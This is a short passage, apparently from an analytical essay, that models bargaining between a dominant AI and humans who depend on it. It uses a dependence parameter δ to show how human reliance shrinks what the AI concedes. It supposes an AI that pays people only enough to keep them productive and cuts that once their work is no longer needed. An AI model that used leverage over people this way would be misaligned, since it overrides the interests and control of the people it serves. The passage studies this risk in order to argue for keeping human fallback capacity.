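Suppose an AI has nearly all the bargaining power but still needs human help. If humans could return to most of their old life, so that δ was 0.2, they would have 0.51 without an agreement, and the AI would have to give them about that much. If reliance had raised δ to 0.8, they would have only 0.13 without an agreement. The AI would still give them 0.33 to keep them productive, but it could reduce that once it no longer needed their work. People could keep δ low by maintaining older systems and practicing with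 them, just as a trained stand-in protects a principal during a dispute.
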